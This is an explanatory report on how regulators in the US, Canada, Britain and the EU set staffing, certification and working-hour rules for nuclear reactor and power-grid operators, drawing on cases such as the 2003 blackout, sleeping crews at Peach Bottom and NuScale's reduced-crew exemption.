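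On the same assumptions, each post that a plant must fill around the clock takes 5.6 people. If a licensed operator costs the company $200,000 a year in pay, benefits and training, one post costs about $1.1 million a year. Two reactors that share a control room need about 28 licence holders, compared with 39 if they have separate rooms. A company planning a small reactor cares so much about a single post because it has far less electricity to spread the cost over than a large plant does.

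The estimate is a minimum for the posts in the table. Many plants also want a separate shift technical advisor, a third reactor operator, and licensed people to plan maintenance or teach. If two operators leave each year and training takes two years, a plant must also have about four trainees at any time.

### Limits on working hours

A plant could reduce the number of licence holders by working each of them harder, so the NRC limits their hours in Part 26, its fitness-for-duty rules. An operator may not work more than:

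- 16 hours in any 24
- 26 hours in any 48
- 72 hours in any seven days

A reactor operator must normally have ten hours off between shifts and a break of at least 34 hours in any nine-day period. Time spent handing over to the next crew doesn't count towards the limits on working hours.

These limits would still allow many exhausting weeks in a row, so the rules also restrict average hours. A plant can either keep each operator to an average of 54 hours a week over a period of up to six weeks or guarantee minimum days off. For operators on twelve-hour shifts, the minimum is an average of two and a half days off a week. Both methods allow about the same hours, since four and a half twelve-hour shifts add up to 54 hours.

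If the plant in the example scheduled everyone for 54 hours in each of their 39 weeks on shift, it could manage with 17 licence holders instead of 23. The hour limits therefore allow about a third more work than a 40-hour week, and a company short of operators has a reason to schedule the extra hours.

The limits are looser for people working on an outage, when a plant shuts down to refuel. During the first 60 days of the outage, operators doing this work need only three days off in each 15-day period. A plant can also waive the limits for an individual, but only if a shift manager decides the extra work is needed to prevent or reduce a safety problem. A supervisor must first assess the person face to face.

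The pending revision of Part 26 could also change the hour limits. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance listed 12 January 2027 as the planned date for the final rule.

### Canada's minimum staff complement

In Canada, each nuclear plant's licence, rather than a national table, specifies a minimum staff complement, meaning the number and qualifications of the staff who must always be on site. Dolecki and McRobbie, who both worked at the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, explain the regulator's approach in *Minimum Staff Complement*. The company must analyse the work systematically and then validate the result. It must show that its staff could control, cool and contain the reactor after any credible event.

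The company works out which events would require the most people, lists the tasks and how long each would take, and tests the proposed crew in exercises. The complement includes people who work outside the control room, such as field operators and emergency responders. A US plant has to meet separate requirements for many of those jobs, so the staffing table alone can't show whether one person would have to do two jobs at once.

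This approach suits Canada's plants, some of which run four reactors from one control room, an arrangement the American table doesn't cover. The approach also gives inspectors a definite number to check and a reason for it. Its weakness is that it depends on the list of credible events. If a company leaves out an accident that affects all four reactors, even an otherwise thorough analysis may produce too small a crew.

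### Britain's licence conditions

Britain relies more on the company's own arrangements. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to each nuclear site licence, and two of them cover much of what individual licences and the staffing table cover in the United States.

Condition 12 requires the company to ensure that only "suitably qualified and experienced" people perform duties that may affect safety. The company must also appoint "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise operations where safety requires it. The company assesses and appoints these people itself, and they need no state examination or individual state licence. ONR can still have someone removed by notifying the company that it considers the person unfit for the role.

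Condition 36 requires the company to maintain adequate financial and human resources. Before changing its organisation or staffing in a way that may affect safety, the company must assess the change and classify it by how much harm it could do if it went wrong. ONR can require the company to get its consent before making a change, and can order the company to stop one already under way. British regulators introduced controls of this kind around 2000, after worries about job cuts and heavy use of contractors in the nuclear industry.

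Companies normally keep a "nuclear baseline", a record of the posts and skills they need to operate safely, and check proposed cuts against it. The baseline can include engineers and maintenance planners who are not counted as control-room staff. A US company could lose many of them and still satisfy the staffing table.

British inspectors can check whether a shift meets the company's own minimum. But the regulations set no minimum number, so inspectors who think the company's is too low must show that its reasoning is inadequate.

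## What must a grid operator be certified to do?

System operators in the United States need a NERC certificate to hold a real-time operating post at a reliability coordinator, a balancing authority or a transmission operator. They must pass a general examination to get the certificate, and their employer must then train them on its part of the grid. Most of these rules became binding after August 2003, when certified operators in Ohio lost control of their grid and didn't realise it until too late.

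### The afternoon of 14 August 2003

The utility FirstEnergy ran the grid in northern Ohio. Shortly after 2:14 p.m. on August 14, 2003, the alarm software in its control room stopped working without warning the operators. The control system was still collecting accurate data, so the operators could have checked the displays one by one if they had known about the fault. Without alarms, they assumed that nothing was wrong, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

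FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic pages when one server failed at 2:41 and another at 2:54. While both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds to refresh. The staff restarted the main server at 3:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but they did not ask the control room whether the alarms worked.

Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of the area's largest lines shut off after touching trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. None was carrying more power than its emergency rating allowed. After each failure, the remaining lines had to carry more.

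People outside the control room noticed signs of trouble and phoned FirstEnergy. American Electric Power, a neighbouring utility, phoned at 2:32 about a line that had briefly tripped. When it phoned again at 3:19, a FirstEnergy operator replied that there had been no alarms and so no problem. Staff at the Perry nuclear plant phoned three times about voltage swings. The reliability coordinator, then named the Midwest ISO, phoned at 3:36 about an overload.

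FirstEnergy's operators rarely told each other about these calls. Some worked across the hall from the others, they kept separate handwritten logs, and they had no wall map showing which lines were out.

At 3:42, almost an hour and a half after the last valid alarm, an operator told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating. Three minutes later the shift supervisor told his manager that they appeared to be losing the system. FirstEnergy still did not declare an emergency. Just before 4:06 another large line tripped, and after that lines and power plants shut down too quickly for anyone to intervene.

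### Why nobody cut off customers

The operators could have stopped the blackout by shedding load, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers to protect the rest. The task force's modelling suggests that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 would have been enough. The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts, about forty times as much. A smaller cut before 3:41 would probably have kept the last critical line in service.

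FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding for this situation, and its operators did not try to shed load manually. They might have struggled even if they had understood the problem at 3:42, with 24 minutes left. The company could disconnect few customers remotely and had to send workers out to switch off the others. It had designed its load-shedding plan for shortages of generation, which usually develop more slowly than line overloads.

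NERC's voluntary policies already gave system operators the responsibility and authority to relieve a dangerous overload. The reliability coordinator lacked formal authority because FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have granted it, but the task force concluded that the coordinator should have issued orders anyway.

All the affected operators at FirstEnergy and at the reliability coordinator held NERC certificates, but the examination covered basic operations and little about emergencies. FirstEnergy relied on experience gained on the job, but its operators had never faced a major disturbance or practised for one in a simulator.

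The task force recommended an independent review of training and certification, including ways to test whether operators could handle unforeseen emergencies. It supported NERC's new requirement for at least five days of emergency training a year, and wanted computer staff to learn what operators need during a failure. It also recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation if they shed load under approved guidelines. An operator who blacks out part of Cleveland will face angry customers and may never be able to prove that she prevented a larger blackout. Section 215, which Congress passed the following year, does not include that protection.

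### From voluntary policies to binding standards

NERC was already certifying operators before the blackout, but it could not fine a company that ignored its policies. Its investigators found that companies had violated those policies seven times on the day of the blackout. Some policies were also too vague to enforce well, and the companies that had to follow them voted on their content.

NERC rewrote its policies as standards, which took effect in April 2005 but were still voluntary. In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted, including four on operating personnel, according to the Federal Register (2010). The approved standards became enforceable that June.

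FERC also told NERC to improve the training rules so that companies would base training on the tasks each job involves and extend it to people the first standards did not cover, such as staff at local transmission control centres and central dispatchers of power plants. NERC replaced the general training standard in 2010 and the credentials standard in 2011.

The current credentials standard, PER-003-2, differs from the 2011 version mainly in a footnote that ties the required certificates to NERC's programme manual. The manual contains the details of examinations and renewal, so NERC can change the requirements for a certificate without amending the standard, much as the NRC can change its reactor examination by revising NUREG-1021.

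### Which posts require which certificate

PER-003-2 covers people in real-time operating posts who perform "reliability-related tasks" for one of the three functions. The person who orders a line out of service usually needs a certificate, but an engineer who studies next summer's demand does not.

NERC requires competence in these subjects:

| Subject | Reliability coordinator | Transmission operator | Balancing authority |
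|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing supply and demand | Yes | – | Yes |
| Transmission operations | Yes | Yes | – |
| Emergency preparedness and operations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System operations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection and control | Yes | Yes | – |
| Voltage and reactive power | Yes | Yes | – |
| Scheduling exchanges with neighbours | Yes | – | Yes |
| Reliability across an interconnected grid | Yes | – | – |

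Four certificates cover these duties. The Reliability Operator certificate is valid for all three functions and is the only one that a reliability coordinator's staff may use. The Balancing, Interchange and Transmission Operator certificate covers the other two functions. Of the remaining two certificates, one for transmission and one for balancing and interchange, each is valid only for its own function.

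An uncertified person may perform these tasks under the direct supervision of a certified operator, who must be stationed at the same operating position and keeps ultimate responsibility for the work. One certified operator therefore can't supervise a whole room of uncertified staff from an office. The exception is still broader than the one for reactor trainees, because it applies to any uncertified worker and has no time limit.

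NERC rates every breach of the standard "Severe", its highest category. A company that lets one certificate lapse for one night gets the same grade as a company with no certified staff. This makes the rule easy to audit, but the grade is a poor guide to how much danger a breach caused.

### The examination and renewal

NERC offers four examinations, one for each certificate. A working group of certified operators writes and maintains them with help from testing consultants. Candidates answer multiple-choice questions on a computer. Because operators all over North America take the same examinations, they can't test local knowledge, such as where the grid around Cleveland is weak.

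Candidates for grid operator certification can schedule and pay for the examination themselves, according to NERC (2025). They do not need a particular degree, previous experience or an employer's sponsorship, and once certified they keep the certificate when they change jobs. Reactor operators, by contrast, cannot apply for a license on their own or keep it when they change jobs.

A certificate lasts three years. To renew it, an operator must complete continuing education from NERC-approved providers. The programme has long required 200 hours for a Reliability Operator, 160 for the combined certificate and 140 for each of the others. At least 30 of these hours must involve simulations, and another 30 must cover NERC's standards.

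An operator who doesn't complete the required hours has her certificate suspended for up to a year. If she still hasn't completed them by then, she loses the certificate and must pass the examination again. Otherwise she never has to retake it, whereas a reactor operator must take a new operating test every year.

NERC tracks certificates and training hours in a central database. In July 2026, it was briefing training providers on its plan to move the database to a new supplier that October (NERC, 2026). The move includes a short period when providers can't upload hours, which could affect an operator who takes her last course just before her renewal date.

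### What the employer must teach

The certificate shows that an operator understands grids in general. A separate standard, PER-005-2, requires her employer to prepare her for its own grid. Under NERC's *Operations Personnel Training*, each reliability coordinator, balancing authority and transmission operator must:

- list the real-time tasks that affect reliability at that company, and review the list every calendar year
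- design training around those tasks and deliver it
- evaluate the training programme every calendar year and make any changes it needs
- verify at least once that each operator can perform every task assigned to her

For example, a transmission company might list relieving an overloaded line into a city as one of its operators' tasks. The training would cover that company's lines and procedures, and an instructor could watch an operator relieve a simulated overload before approving her to do it alone. The standard requires the company to verify her ability again only if it changes the task, and it must do so within six months of the change.

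Some companies must also provide emergency training with a simulator or similar technology. The rule covers companies that control equipment subject to an "interconnection reliability operating limit", whose violation could cause instability or cascading failures, and companies with special protection systems or operating guides for such violations. Other companies can choose different methods.

NERC's first binding standard required five days of emergency training a year, and its replacement required 32 hours every twelve months. PER-005-2 sets no minimum, so a company can fit the training to its own risks, but an auditor can no longer check compliance just by counting hours. Operators must still complete simulation hours under the continuing education rules to keep their certificates, which partly makes up for the lack of a minimum.

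PER-005-2 also covers "operations support personnel", who must learn how their work affects real-time tasks. NERC's glossary limits this term to people who coordinate outages, assess the grid for the current or next day, or set its operating limits. The definition leaves out the computer staff who maintain the alarms, like the staff who restarted FirstEnergy's server without checking with the control room. In 2007 FERC asked NERC to consider including them, but the standard still doesn't require them to be trained.

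NERC has addressed the alarm failure more directly by requiring transmission operators and some others to have equipment that alerts system operators when the alarm software stops working. This is probably more reliable than expecting operators to notice that they haven't heard an alarm for an hour.

### Authority to act and to shed load

An early NERC standard, PER-001, required companies to give their operating personnel the responsibility and authority to act in real time. NERC retired that standard when it rewrote the operating rules. The current standards place the duty on the organisation instead. TOP-001 requires a transmission operator or balancing authority to maintain reliability through its own actions or by instructing others, and IRO-001 gives reliability coordinators a similar duty.

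The recipient of such an instruction must obey unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. If a transmission operator tells a power plant to cut its output when prices are high, the plant must comply even if it loses money. This rule settles the kind of doubt the Midwest ISO faced in 2003, when its authority depended on an agreement FirstEnergy hadn't signed.

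EOP-011, the standard on emergency operations, requires companies to plan for manual load shedding that operators can carry out quickly enough to deal with the emergency. Companies must also minimise overlap with automatic load shedding, otherwise an operator could order the disconnection of a neighbourhood that automatic equipment had already disconnected. Operators have no more than thirty minutes to correct a violation of the limits that protect against cascading failures.

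The rules still give individual system operators authority in one respect, because companies must let them approve planned outages of monitoring and control equipment. The computer department therefore can't take down the alarms for maintenance without the operators' approval. The standards don't expressly give an operator the final say over her managers on load shedding. A sensible company writes that into its procedures, because an operator with only a few minutes to act shouldn't spend them seeking a manager's approval.

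### How many operators must be on shift?

No NERC standard sets a minimum number of certified operators, and each company decides which posts it needs. One certified person can be enough for a small transmission operator that assigns all the night's work to one post. A large organisation such as PJM needs many more.

Reliability coordinators were once explicitly required to have trained and certified operators on duty 24 hours a day, seven days a week, under the version of PER-004 that took effect in April 2005, according to NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (2005). PER-004-2, the last version, kept that wording. The rule meant at least one certified operator had to be on duty at all times, and it did not apply to transmission operators or balancing authorities.

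The industry held its final ballot on retiring PER-004-2 in April 2018 (NERC, 2018). FERC approved the retirement on 21 November, in the same order that approved PER-003-2. PER-004-2 was retired because other standards already covered its requirements, according to the Electric Reliability Law Blog's *FERC Approves Reliability Standard PER-003-2* (2018).

In a control room run in the usual way, the current standards together still require certified operators overnight. Reliability coordinators must monitor the grid continually and ensure that a person or system assesses its condition at least every thirty minutes. If people do that work at 3 a.m., PER-003-2 requires them to be certified. The old rule required certified people to be there at that hour, whatever posts the company listed. Because the current requirement depends on combining several standards, a company could more easily argue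 that it may leave a control room empty overnight.

Alberta included the old requirement in its own rules. AESO's *Reliability Coordination*, which took effect in May 2015, required the province's grid operator to have certified staff on duty 24 hours a day.

### Power plants, wind farms and solar farms

PER-003-2 does not apply to generator operators, the companies that run power plants, so their staff do not need NERC certificates, even if they control thousands of megawatts. Reactor operators need NRC licences, but for nuclear safety reasons.

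PER-005-2 requires some training for people at a central dispatch centre who receive instructions from grid operators and may turn them into specific instructions for several plants. For example, if a balancing authority asks a company to cut output by 300 megawatts, a dispatcher who decides which plants should make the cuts must be trained. The standard excludes dispatchers who only pass on an order for a named plant, as well as operators at the plant itself. A later standard, PER-006-1, requires plant operators to learn how protection systems affect their generators.

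One control centre often runs dozens of wind and solar sites in several states, with nobody permanently at most of them. A mistake there could remove more generation from the grid than the failure of a large conventional plant. Yet a dispatcher who can stop all the turbines at these sites needs only the employer's training, while a transmission operator's staff need certificates even if they control only a few lines. NERC's cybersecurity standards, by contrast, become stricter as a control centre handles more generation.

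NERC has also been registering the owners and operators of smaller wind, solar and battery sites, generally those of about 20 megawatts or more that its earlier criteria did not cover. The *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (March 2026) from ReliabilityFirst, NERC's regional body for parts of the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic, announced advisory sessions for these companies. Registration makes them answerable to NERC but does not require them to employ certified operators.

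Some transmission owners have local control centres whose staff can operate transmission lines without waiting for instructions from the transmission operator. PER-005-2 requires these staff to be trained and their abilities verified, but PER-003-2 doesn't require them to hold certificates. NERC's rules don't cover operators who run only the lower-voltage networks that deliver power to homes.

### Penalties

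The Federal Power Act allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, and inflation adjustments have raised that to more than $1.5 million. When NERC and its regional bodies set a penalty, they consider how much risk the requirement addresses and how serious the breach was. A missing certificate gets the highest rating on both. They also consider the company's record and whether it reported the problem itself. They close many minor cases without a fine.

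The largest penalties have followed blackouts. On 8 September 2011, about 2.7 million customers lost power in southern California, Arizona and Mexico. Before the blackout, software at the Imperial Irrigation District, a public utility in southern California, had shown that losing one transformer would overload another, but the district's operator wasn't watching the results. In 2014 the district agreed to a $12 million settlement, $9 million of which went to improving its system.

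That case concerned operating and planning standards, not missing certificates. An auditor who had checked only credentials beforehand could have missed the problem, since a certified operator can still fail to look at the right screen. The district paid rather than the operator, but NERC can revoke an individual's certificate for serious misconduct, such as cheating in the examination.

### The European Union's approach

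In the European Union, the company that runs the transmission grid certifies its own operators. Regulation 2017/1485, the EU's guideline on operating electricity transmission systems, requires each company to train the employees who run its grid in real time. The training must cover equipment, procedures, cooperation with neighbouring grids and responses to exceptional situations.

Training must include supervised work in the control room and practice in a simulated one. An employee needs a certificate to work in the control room unsupervised, and must pass a formal assessment to earn it. The assessment can be a written or oral examination, a practical test or a combination. The company decides what the assessment includes and what counts as a pass. It must keep the results and show them to the national regulator on request.

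A European certificate can last up to five years before the company must renew it, compared with three in North America. The company sets the criteria for extending it and may consider continued training and practical experience. The European regulation doesn't set a minimum number of operators per shift either.

The European assessment can test how an operator would run her own grid. But her employer sets and marks it, and a company short of staff may be tempted to make it easier. The American examination is more independent but less specific to the operator's grid, so PER-005-2 also requires a check by the employer. Neither system has an outside examiner watch each new operator handle an emergency in a simulator, as the NRC does for reactor operators.

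Europe has also gone further in defining when a grid is in trouble. The task force had asked for clear definitions of normal, alert and emergency conditions, because the companies involved in the 2003 blackout disagreed on whether they faced an emergency. The EU regulation defines those three states, plus blackout and restoration, and requires each company to determine in real time which one its grid is in. It also makes English the default language between operators of neighbouring grids, so that whoever answers a warning call from across a border can understand it.

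## Have the rules kept qualified and alert people at their posts?

Staffing rules at US reactors have kept posts filled more reliably than they have kept operators awake. Known gaps in staffing have mostly lasted seconds or minutes, but at one plant the crew slept on duty for months before the NRC found out.

### Peach Bottom, 1987

On 24 March 1987, the NRC's regional office received a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors. The agency confirmed this within a week. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reported that for at least five months, mostly on the shift from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., reactor operators, senior operators and shift supervisors had periodically slept or ignored their duties. Stello (1988) told the NRC's commissioners in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*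 that the staff had also played video games, read material unrelated to the job and at times left the control-room area unattended. At least twice, three of the four people running the plant were asleep at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

On 31 March the NRC ordered the company to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours and to keep Unit 2, already shut for refuelling, shut down. The NRC acted because it no longer trusted the company to run the plant safely, although there had been no accident. It called continued operation an immediate threat to the public.

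Some of the crew's supervisors took part in the sleeping, so they could not be relied on to stop it. The NRC found that managers at every level of the plant either knew about it and tolerated it or should have known. The company's quality-assurance staff, whose job was to check on the operators independently, also missed it.

So did the NRC, although it had good reason to be suspicious. In June 1985, one of its inspectors saw an operator at the Unit 3 panel with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator said he was only pretending to sleep to fool the inspector. A year later the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a string of operator errors and warned its chairman about complacency. Thomas Murley, the NRC's head of reactor regulation, described this history to Maryland's members of Congress in February 1988. Gutierrez (1987), *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom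 Control Room*, a memo by an NRC lawyer in the same file as Murley's testimony, records a third-hand claim that an operator twice had to wake an NRC inspector there.

Sleeping on duty was already against the rules, but it was hard to detect. Rosters and head counts do not show whether a crew is awake, and people sit up when an inspector walks in. Only people who were there every night could easily have known, and the plant's management discouraged them from speaking up.

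The NRC's later list of management failures, in the same file as Gutierrez's memo, also included too few staff, excessive overtime and shift work that offered no path to a better job. The plant had kept its posts filled partly by working its staff to exhaustion.

### Reopening the plant

The company submitted its first restart plan in August 1987. The NRC found that the plan did not acknowledge head office's failure to recognise the problem, and the company had to revise it. By the time the plant reopened, the company had replaced the whole chain of managers responsible for operations, put a shift manager with an engineering degree on every crew, and swapped the high-backed chairs in the control room for less comfortable ones.

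The commissioners lifted the order in April 1989. Unit 2 restarted on 22 May, almost 26 months after the order, and Unit 3 on 11 December, according to *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* (Lochbaum, 2018), a critical account written for the Union of Concerned Scientists. Of the 39 operators at the plant in April, 24 had worked there when it was shut down.

The NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million, then a record. It also fined 33 present and former operators between $500 and $1,000 each, its first civil penalties against individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The shutdown cost far more, about $250 million by the newspaper's estimate, including replacement electricity and plant modifications. The cost of the Peach Bottom shutdown gave other companies a strong financial reason to check on their own night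 shifts.

Twenty years later, security guards at the same plant were also found to be sleeping on duty. In April 2007 the NRC asked the owner about a report of sleeping guards, and the owner replied that the guards were attentive. NRC inspectors who visited in August reached the same conclusion. In September a New York television station broadcast a guard's videos of his colleagues asleep, including one filmed twelve days before the inspectors' finding. The inspection had failed in much the same way as NRC oversight had twenty years earlier. The NRC did not fine the company or close the plant, which Lochbaum considers inconsistent with its response in 1987. A milder penalty is defensible, though, because sleeping guards are less immediately dangerous than sleeping operators.

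### Asleep at Pilgrim, online in Arkansas

At about 4:40 a.m. on 29 June 2004, a control-room supervisor at the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts fell asleep in his chair for about four minutes. A reactor operator saw him but did not wake him. A co-worker filmed him on a mobile phone, according to the Associated Press. The shift manager then saw him nodding and slammed a desk, but let him keep working and did not mention it when he met the plant's operations managers two hours later.

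The NRC opened an investigation in late August. According to its *EA-05-039* (2005), it eventually fined the company $60,000 and gave it no credit for identifying the violations, because the company had not found them itself. The staffing rule had put several qualified people close enough to notice the problem, and one of them ended it. Two months earlier, after somebody fell asleep in a break room, shift managers had been told to talk to their crews about the same problem.

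Between October 2023 and January 2024, a reactor operator at Arkansas Nuclear One visited hundreds of websites on a control-room laptop while he was assigned to the controls, though he knew this was forbidden. He told investigators that browsing kept him alert during monotonous shifts and was better than risking sleep, according to the NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One, Unit 1* (2025).

His employer, Entergy, discovered the browsing, searched its computer records and told the NRC. According to the NRC's final notice, the agency considered a $180,000 fine but dropped it because the company had found, reported and corrected the problem. The operator received a formal notice that he had broken the conditions of his licence, and no longer works at the plant. In an earlier Entergy case, nine operators at the River Bend plant in Louisiana used the internet in the control room in early 2010. The NRC (2012)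 proposed a $140,000 fine, partly because the company was slow to correct the problem.

The Arkansas operator deserves some sympathy. The law required him to watch a machine that almost never needed intervention, and people are bad at that. A ban on browsing removes one distraction but doesn't make the job less dull. Computer logs can reveal an operator who is shopping online, but not one who is staring at the panel and thinking about something else.

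### Empty chairs

Missing staff are easier to detect. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) describes seven occasions between 1992 and 1994 when control rooms fell below the legal minimum, for anything from a few seconds to 22 minutes:

- At Hope Creek in New Jersey, two senior operators left by different exits, each believing that the other was staying. The reactor operators noticed and paged one of them, who was back within three minutes.
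- At Byron in Illinois, the only senior operator in the room went to look at some equipment. Nobody realised for about 22 minutes, until a worker phoned and asked for the supervisor.
- At H. B. Robinson in South Carolina, every licensed operator stepped away from the controls for five to ten seconds at full power. The shift technical advisor, who had no licence, called one back.
- At Shearon Harris in North Carolina, both reactor operators walked out for about four minutes. A trainee noticed that nobody was supervising him.

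Most of these lapses came from honest confusion over who was in charge, and some plants responded by attaching clips or bands to security cards to remind operators not to leave the control room. In these four cases, a colleague or a phone call revealed the gap in staffing. The presence rule is clear enough for a trainee to see when someone has broken it, which is an advantage over a duty to be attentive.

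An operator can be at the controls and still not know that the reactor's condition is changing. In 1996 the NRC fined the St. Lucie plant in Florida $50,000 because an operator left the controls without telling his replacement that the neutron-absorbing boron in the cooling water was being diluted, which tends to raise the reactor's power.

### How many violations come to light?

In 2024 the NRC took 14 escalated actions against individuals across all the industries it regulates, according to its *Enforcement Program Annual Report*. Nine cited the conditions of an operator's licence. Seven of those concerned the rule on returning to shift work after too little time at the controls, and the other two concerned the rules on alcohol and drugs. In one of the seven, an operator at the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan resumed licensed work without completing a plant tour or reviewing the handover procedures,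 according to the NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Individuals*. In one of the alcohol and drug cases, an operator at FitzPatrick in New York refused to give a sample when the plant picked him for a random test, the NRC reported.

The NRC's *2025 Individual Actions* (2025) lists ten notices up to mid-September of that year. At least six involved operators' licences, including the Arkansas case and one in which an operator at Oconee in South Carolina worked under the influence of alcohol. The agency had issued two more by 11 February 2026. It proposed no fines against reactor companies in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026).

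A few thousand people hold these licences, so the rate of known serious violations is very low. That rate is more reliable for some violations than for others. Random tests and training records probably catch a fair share of drug use and missed paperwork, but no comparable check exists for sleep or inattention. A count made in February 1987 would have missed all the violations at Peach Bottom.

### Are there enough operators?

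Neither the NRC nor NERC appears to publish a count of vacant operator posts. A company that covers a vacancy with overtime stays within the rules as long as nobody exceeds the hour limits. Nuclear plants must report each year how often they waived those limits. The reports give some warning of a shortage, but a plant can be badly short of operators without waiving the limits.

The recent evidence is indirect. Demand for reactor operators is rising as owners reopen closed plants. Palisades in Michigan, which shut in 2022, needed licensed operators again before it could regain its operating status in August 2025. A closed plant cannot simply rehire its old crew, because operators' licences end with their jobs.

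In May 2025 a presidential order set a goal of having ten new large reactors under construction by 2030. Based on the staffing estimates given earlier, ten reactors would need about 230 licence holders if each had its own control room and site, or about 140 if they shared control rooms in pairs. Either number would be a small addition to the national total. Timing is harder, because the crews must qualify before the first fuel is loaded.

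Portable certificates make recruiting easier for grid companies, but they also let richer companies hire away staff from poorer ones. Public bodies can also lose staff through political decisions. In early 2025 the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that runs most of the high-voltage grid in the Pacific Northwest, lost several hundred employees to government job cuts and then called some back. It is unclear how many held certificates.

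None of this proves a national shortage in 2026. Local shortages seem more likely, at reopened plants and at small grid companies where two resignations could leave the night shift short-staffed.

### What regulators relaxed in 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic threatened to cause a shortage of operators everywhere at once. One infected operator could send a whole crew into quarantine, and the test centres where new system operators took their exams were closing.

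On 18 March 2020, FERC and NERC announced that they would accept the pandemic as a reason for failing to obtain or maintain the certificates required by PER-003-2. The relief ran from 1 March to 31 December. A company that put uncertified people in posts that required certification had to notify its regional NERC body and its reliability coordinator. The same announcement postponed on-site audits, one of the main checks on the rule, until at least the end of July.

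Ten days later the NRC offered nuclear plants relief from the limits on working hours. A plant that could not meet the limits because of the pandemic could request an exemption for 60 days. It had to follow substitute limits:

- no more than 16 hours' work in any 24, and 86 in any seven days
- at least ten hours off between shifts
- no more than 14 twelve-hour shifts on consecutive days
- at least six days off in any 30

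Someone working twelve-hour shifts to the last of these limits would average about 67 hours a week, compared with the usual ceiling of 54. In 2020 the NRC accepted more fatigue to reduce the risk of having nobody to relieve the crew. It required plants to watch workers for signs of tiredness and to let them declare themselves unfit. The exemption did not change the staffing table. In March 1989, by contrast, the NRC had tightened the limit on hours at Peach Bottom by writing a maximum of 60 a week into the plant's licences, according to Lochbaum.

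The NRC also let plants apply to postpone requalification training and tests, which often put a full crew and its instructors in one simulator. It decided each request individually. The risk from a delay of a few months was probably small, since the operators had already qualified and most were still working regular shifts.

It is hard to establish how much companies used this relief. The NRC approved working-hour exemptions for a number of plants, but a plant could obtain one as a precaution without anyone working the longer hours. For the grid, the notices to regional bodies did not provide a public count of the shifts that uncertified people worked.

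### Living at work

Some grid operators protected their certified staff by isolating them. In March 2020, 37 employees of the New York Independent System Operator, which runs the state's grid, volunteered to live at its two control centres near Albany. They slept in trailers and had contact with their families only by phone or video. PJM also housed control-room crews on site, and several nuclear companies stocked beds and food in case they had to do the same.

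Sequestration kept qualified people available without changing any rule. It suits a control room because the crew is small and the work can't be done from home. But it is hard on the volunteers, who after a few weeks away from home may be in no better state than someone working overtime. It would do little for a company that already had too few operators.

### Do waivers undermine the rule?

A sceptic could say that FERC and NERC relaxed the certification mandate almost at once. They offered relief to the whole industry five days after the national emergency declaration, before most companies could have shown that they were short of certified staff. If a regulator can excuse the credential that easily, a company might reasonably ask why it needs it in normal times.

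The terms of the relief suggest otherwise. It had end dates, and companies had to request it in advance or report using it. The NRC replaced one set of hour limits with another, so inspectors still had limits to enforce. PER-003-2 took full effect again when the relief ended. Without a lawful waiver, a company with half its crew in quarantine would have had to leave a post empty or break the rule without reporting it.

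The second reading seems more accurate for the NRC's working-hour exemptions, which also left a record for each plant. It fits the grid relief less well, because that relief set no minimum training for uncertified people working as operators, although employers still had their own training duties, and it began just as auditors stopped visiting.

The enforcement record gives another reason to prefer formal waivers. At Peach Bottom, supervisors let the crew sleep on duty without applying to relax any rule or notifying the NRC. The practice had no end date and continued until someone outside the chain of command heard about it.

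## How does a plant get approval for a smaller crew?

A company that wants fewer operators than the staffing table requires must ask the NRC for an exemption, which lets one plant depart from a rule if the company shows that the plant will still be safe. The company has to explain what its operators will do, work out how much they can handle, and test the plan, usually with crews in a simulator. The fullest public example is NuScale Power, a US designer of small reactors. In May 2021 the NRC's staff accepted its case for three operators to run twelve reactors from one control room.

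### Why companies want fewer operators

NuScale designed its original reactors, called modules, to produce 50 megawatts of electricity each, about a twentieth as much as a large reactor. The modules sit in a pool of water. In an accident, valves open and natural circulation carries heat from the core to the pool without pumps or electricity. In a staffing report that includes the NRC's evaluation, NuScale (2021) argued that these "passive" safety systems, together with automation and simpler operation, leave the crew with much less to do. The NRC's *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (2021), a staff paper for the commissioners, accepts the central point. Automatic actions keep each module safe without operator help for at least 72 hours after any accident in the plant's main safety analysis.

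The company also objects to the existing staffing rules. The table does not cover a control room like NuScale's, and a separate requirement for an operator at the controls of each fuelled reactor could mean twelve operators for its twelve modules. NuScale says staffing decisions are "more appropriately based on features unique to the design". The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power, agrees. Its *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process* recommends letting designers show how each design meets safety objectives, without having to seek exemptions.

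The other reason is money. The table below assumes, as before, that each round-the-clock post takes 5.6 people and that each person costs $200,000 a year. It also assumes that the plants average 90 percent of full output over the year.

| Plant | Licensed posts | Cost per megawatt per year | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1,000-megawatt reactor | 4 | $4,500 | $0.57 |
| One 50-megawatt reactor | 4 | $90,000 | $11.40 |
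| Twelve 50-megawatt modules | 12 | $22,400 | $2.80 |
| Twelve 50-megawatt modules | 6 | $11,200 | $1.40 |
| Twelve 50-megawatt modules | 3 | $5,600 | $0.70 |

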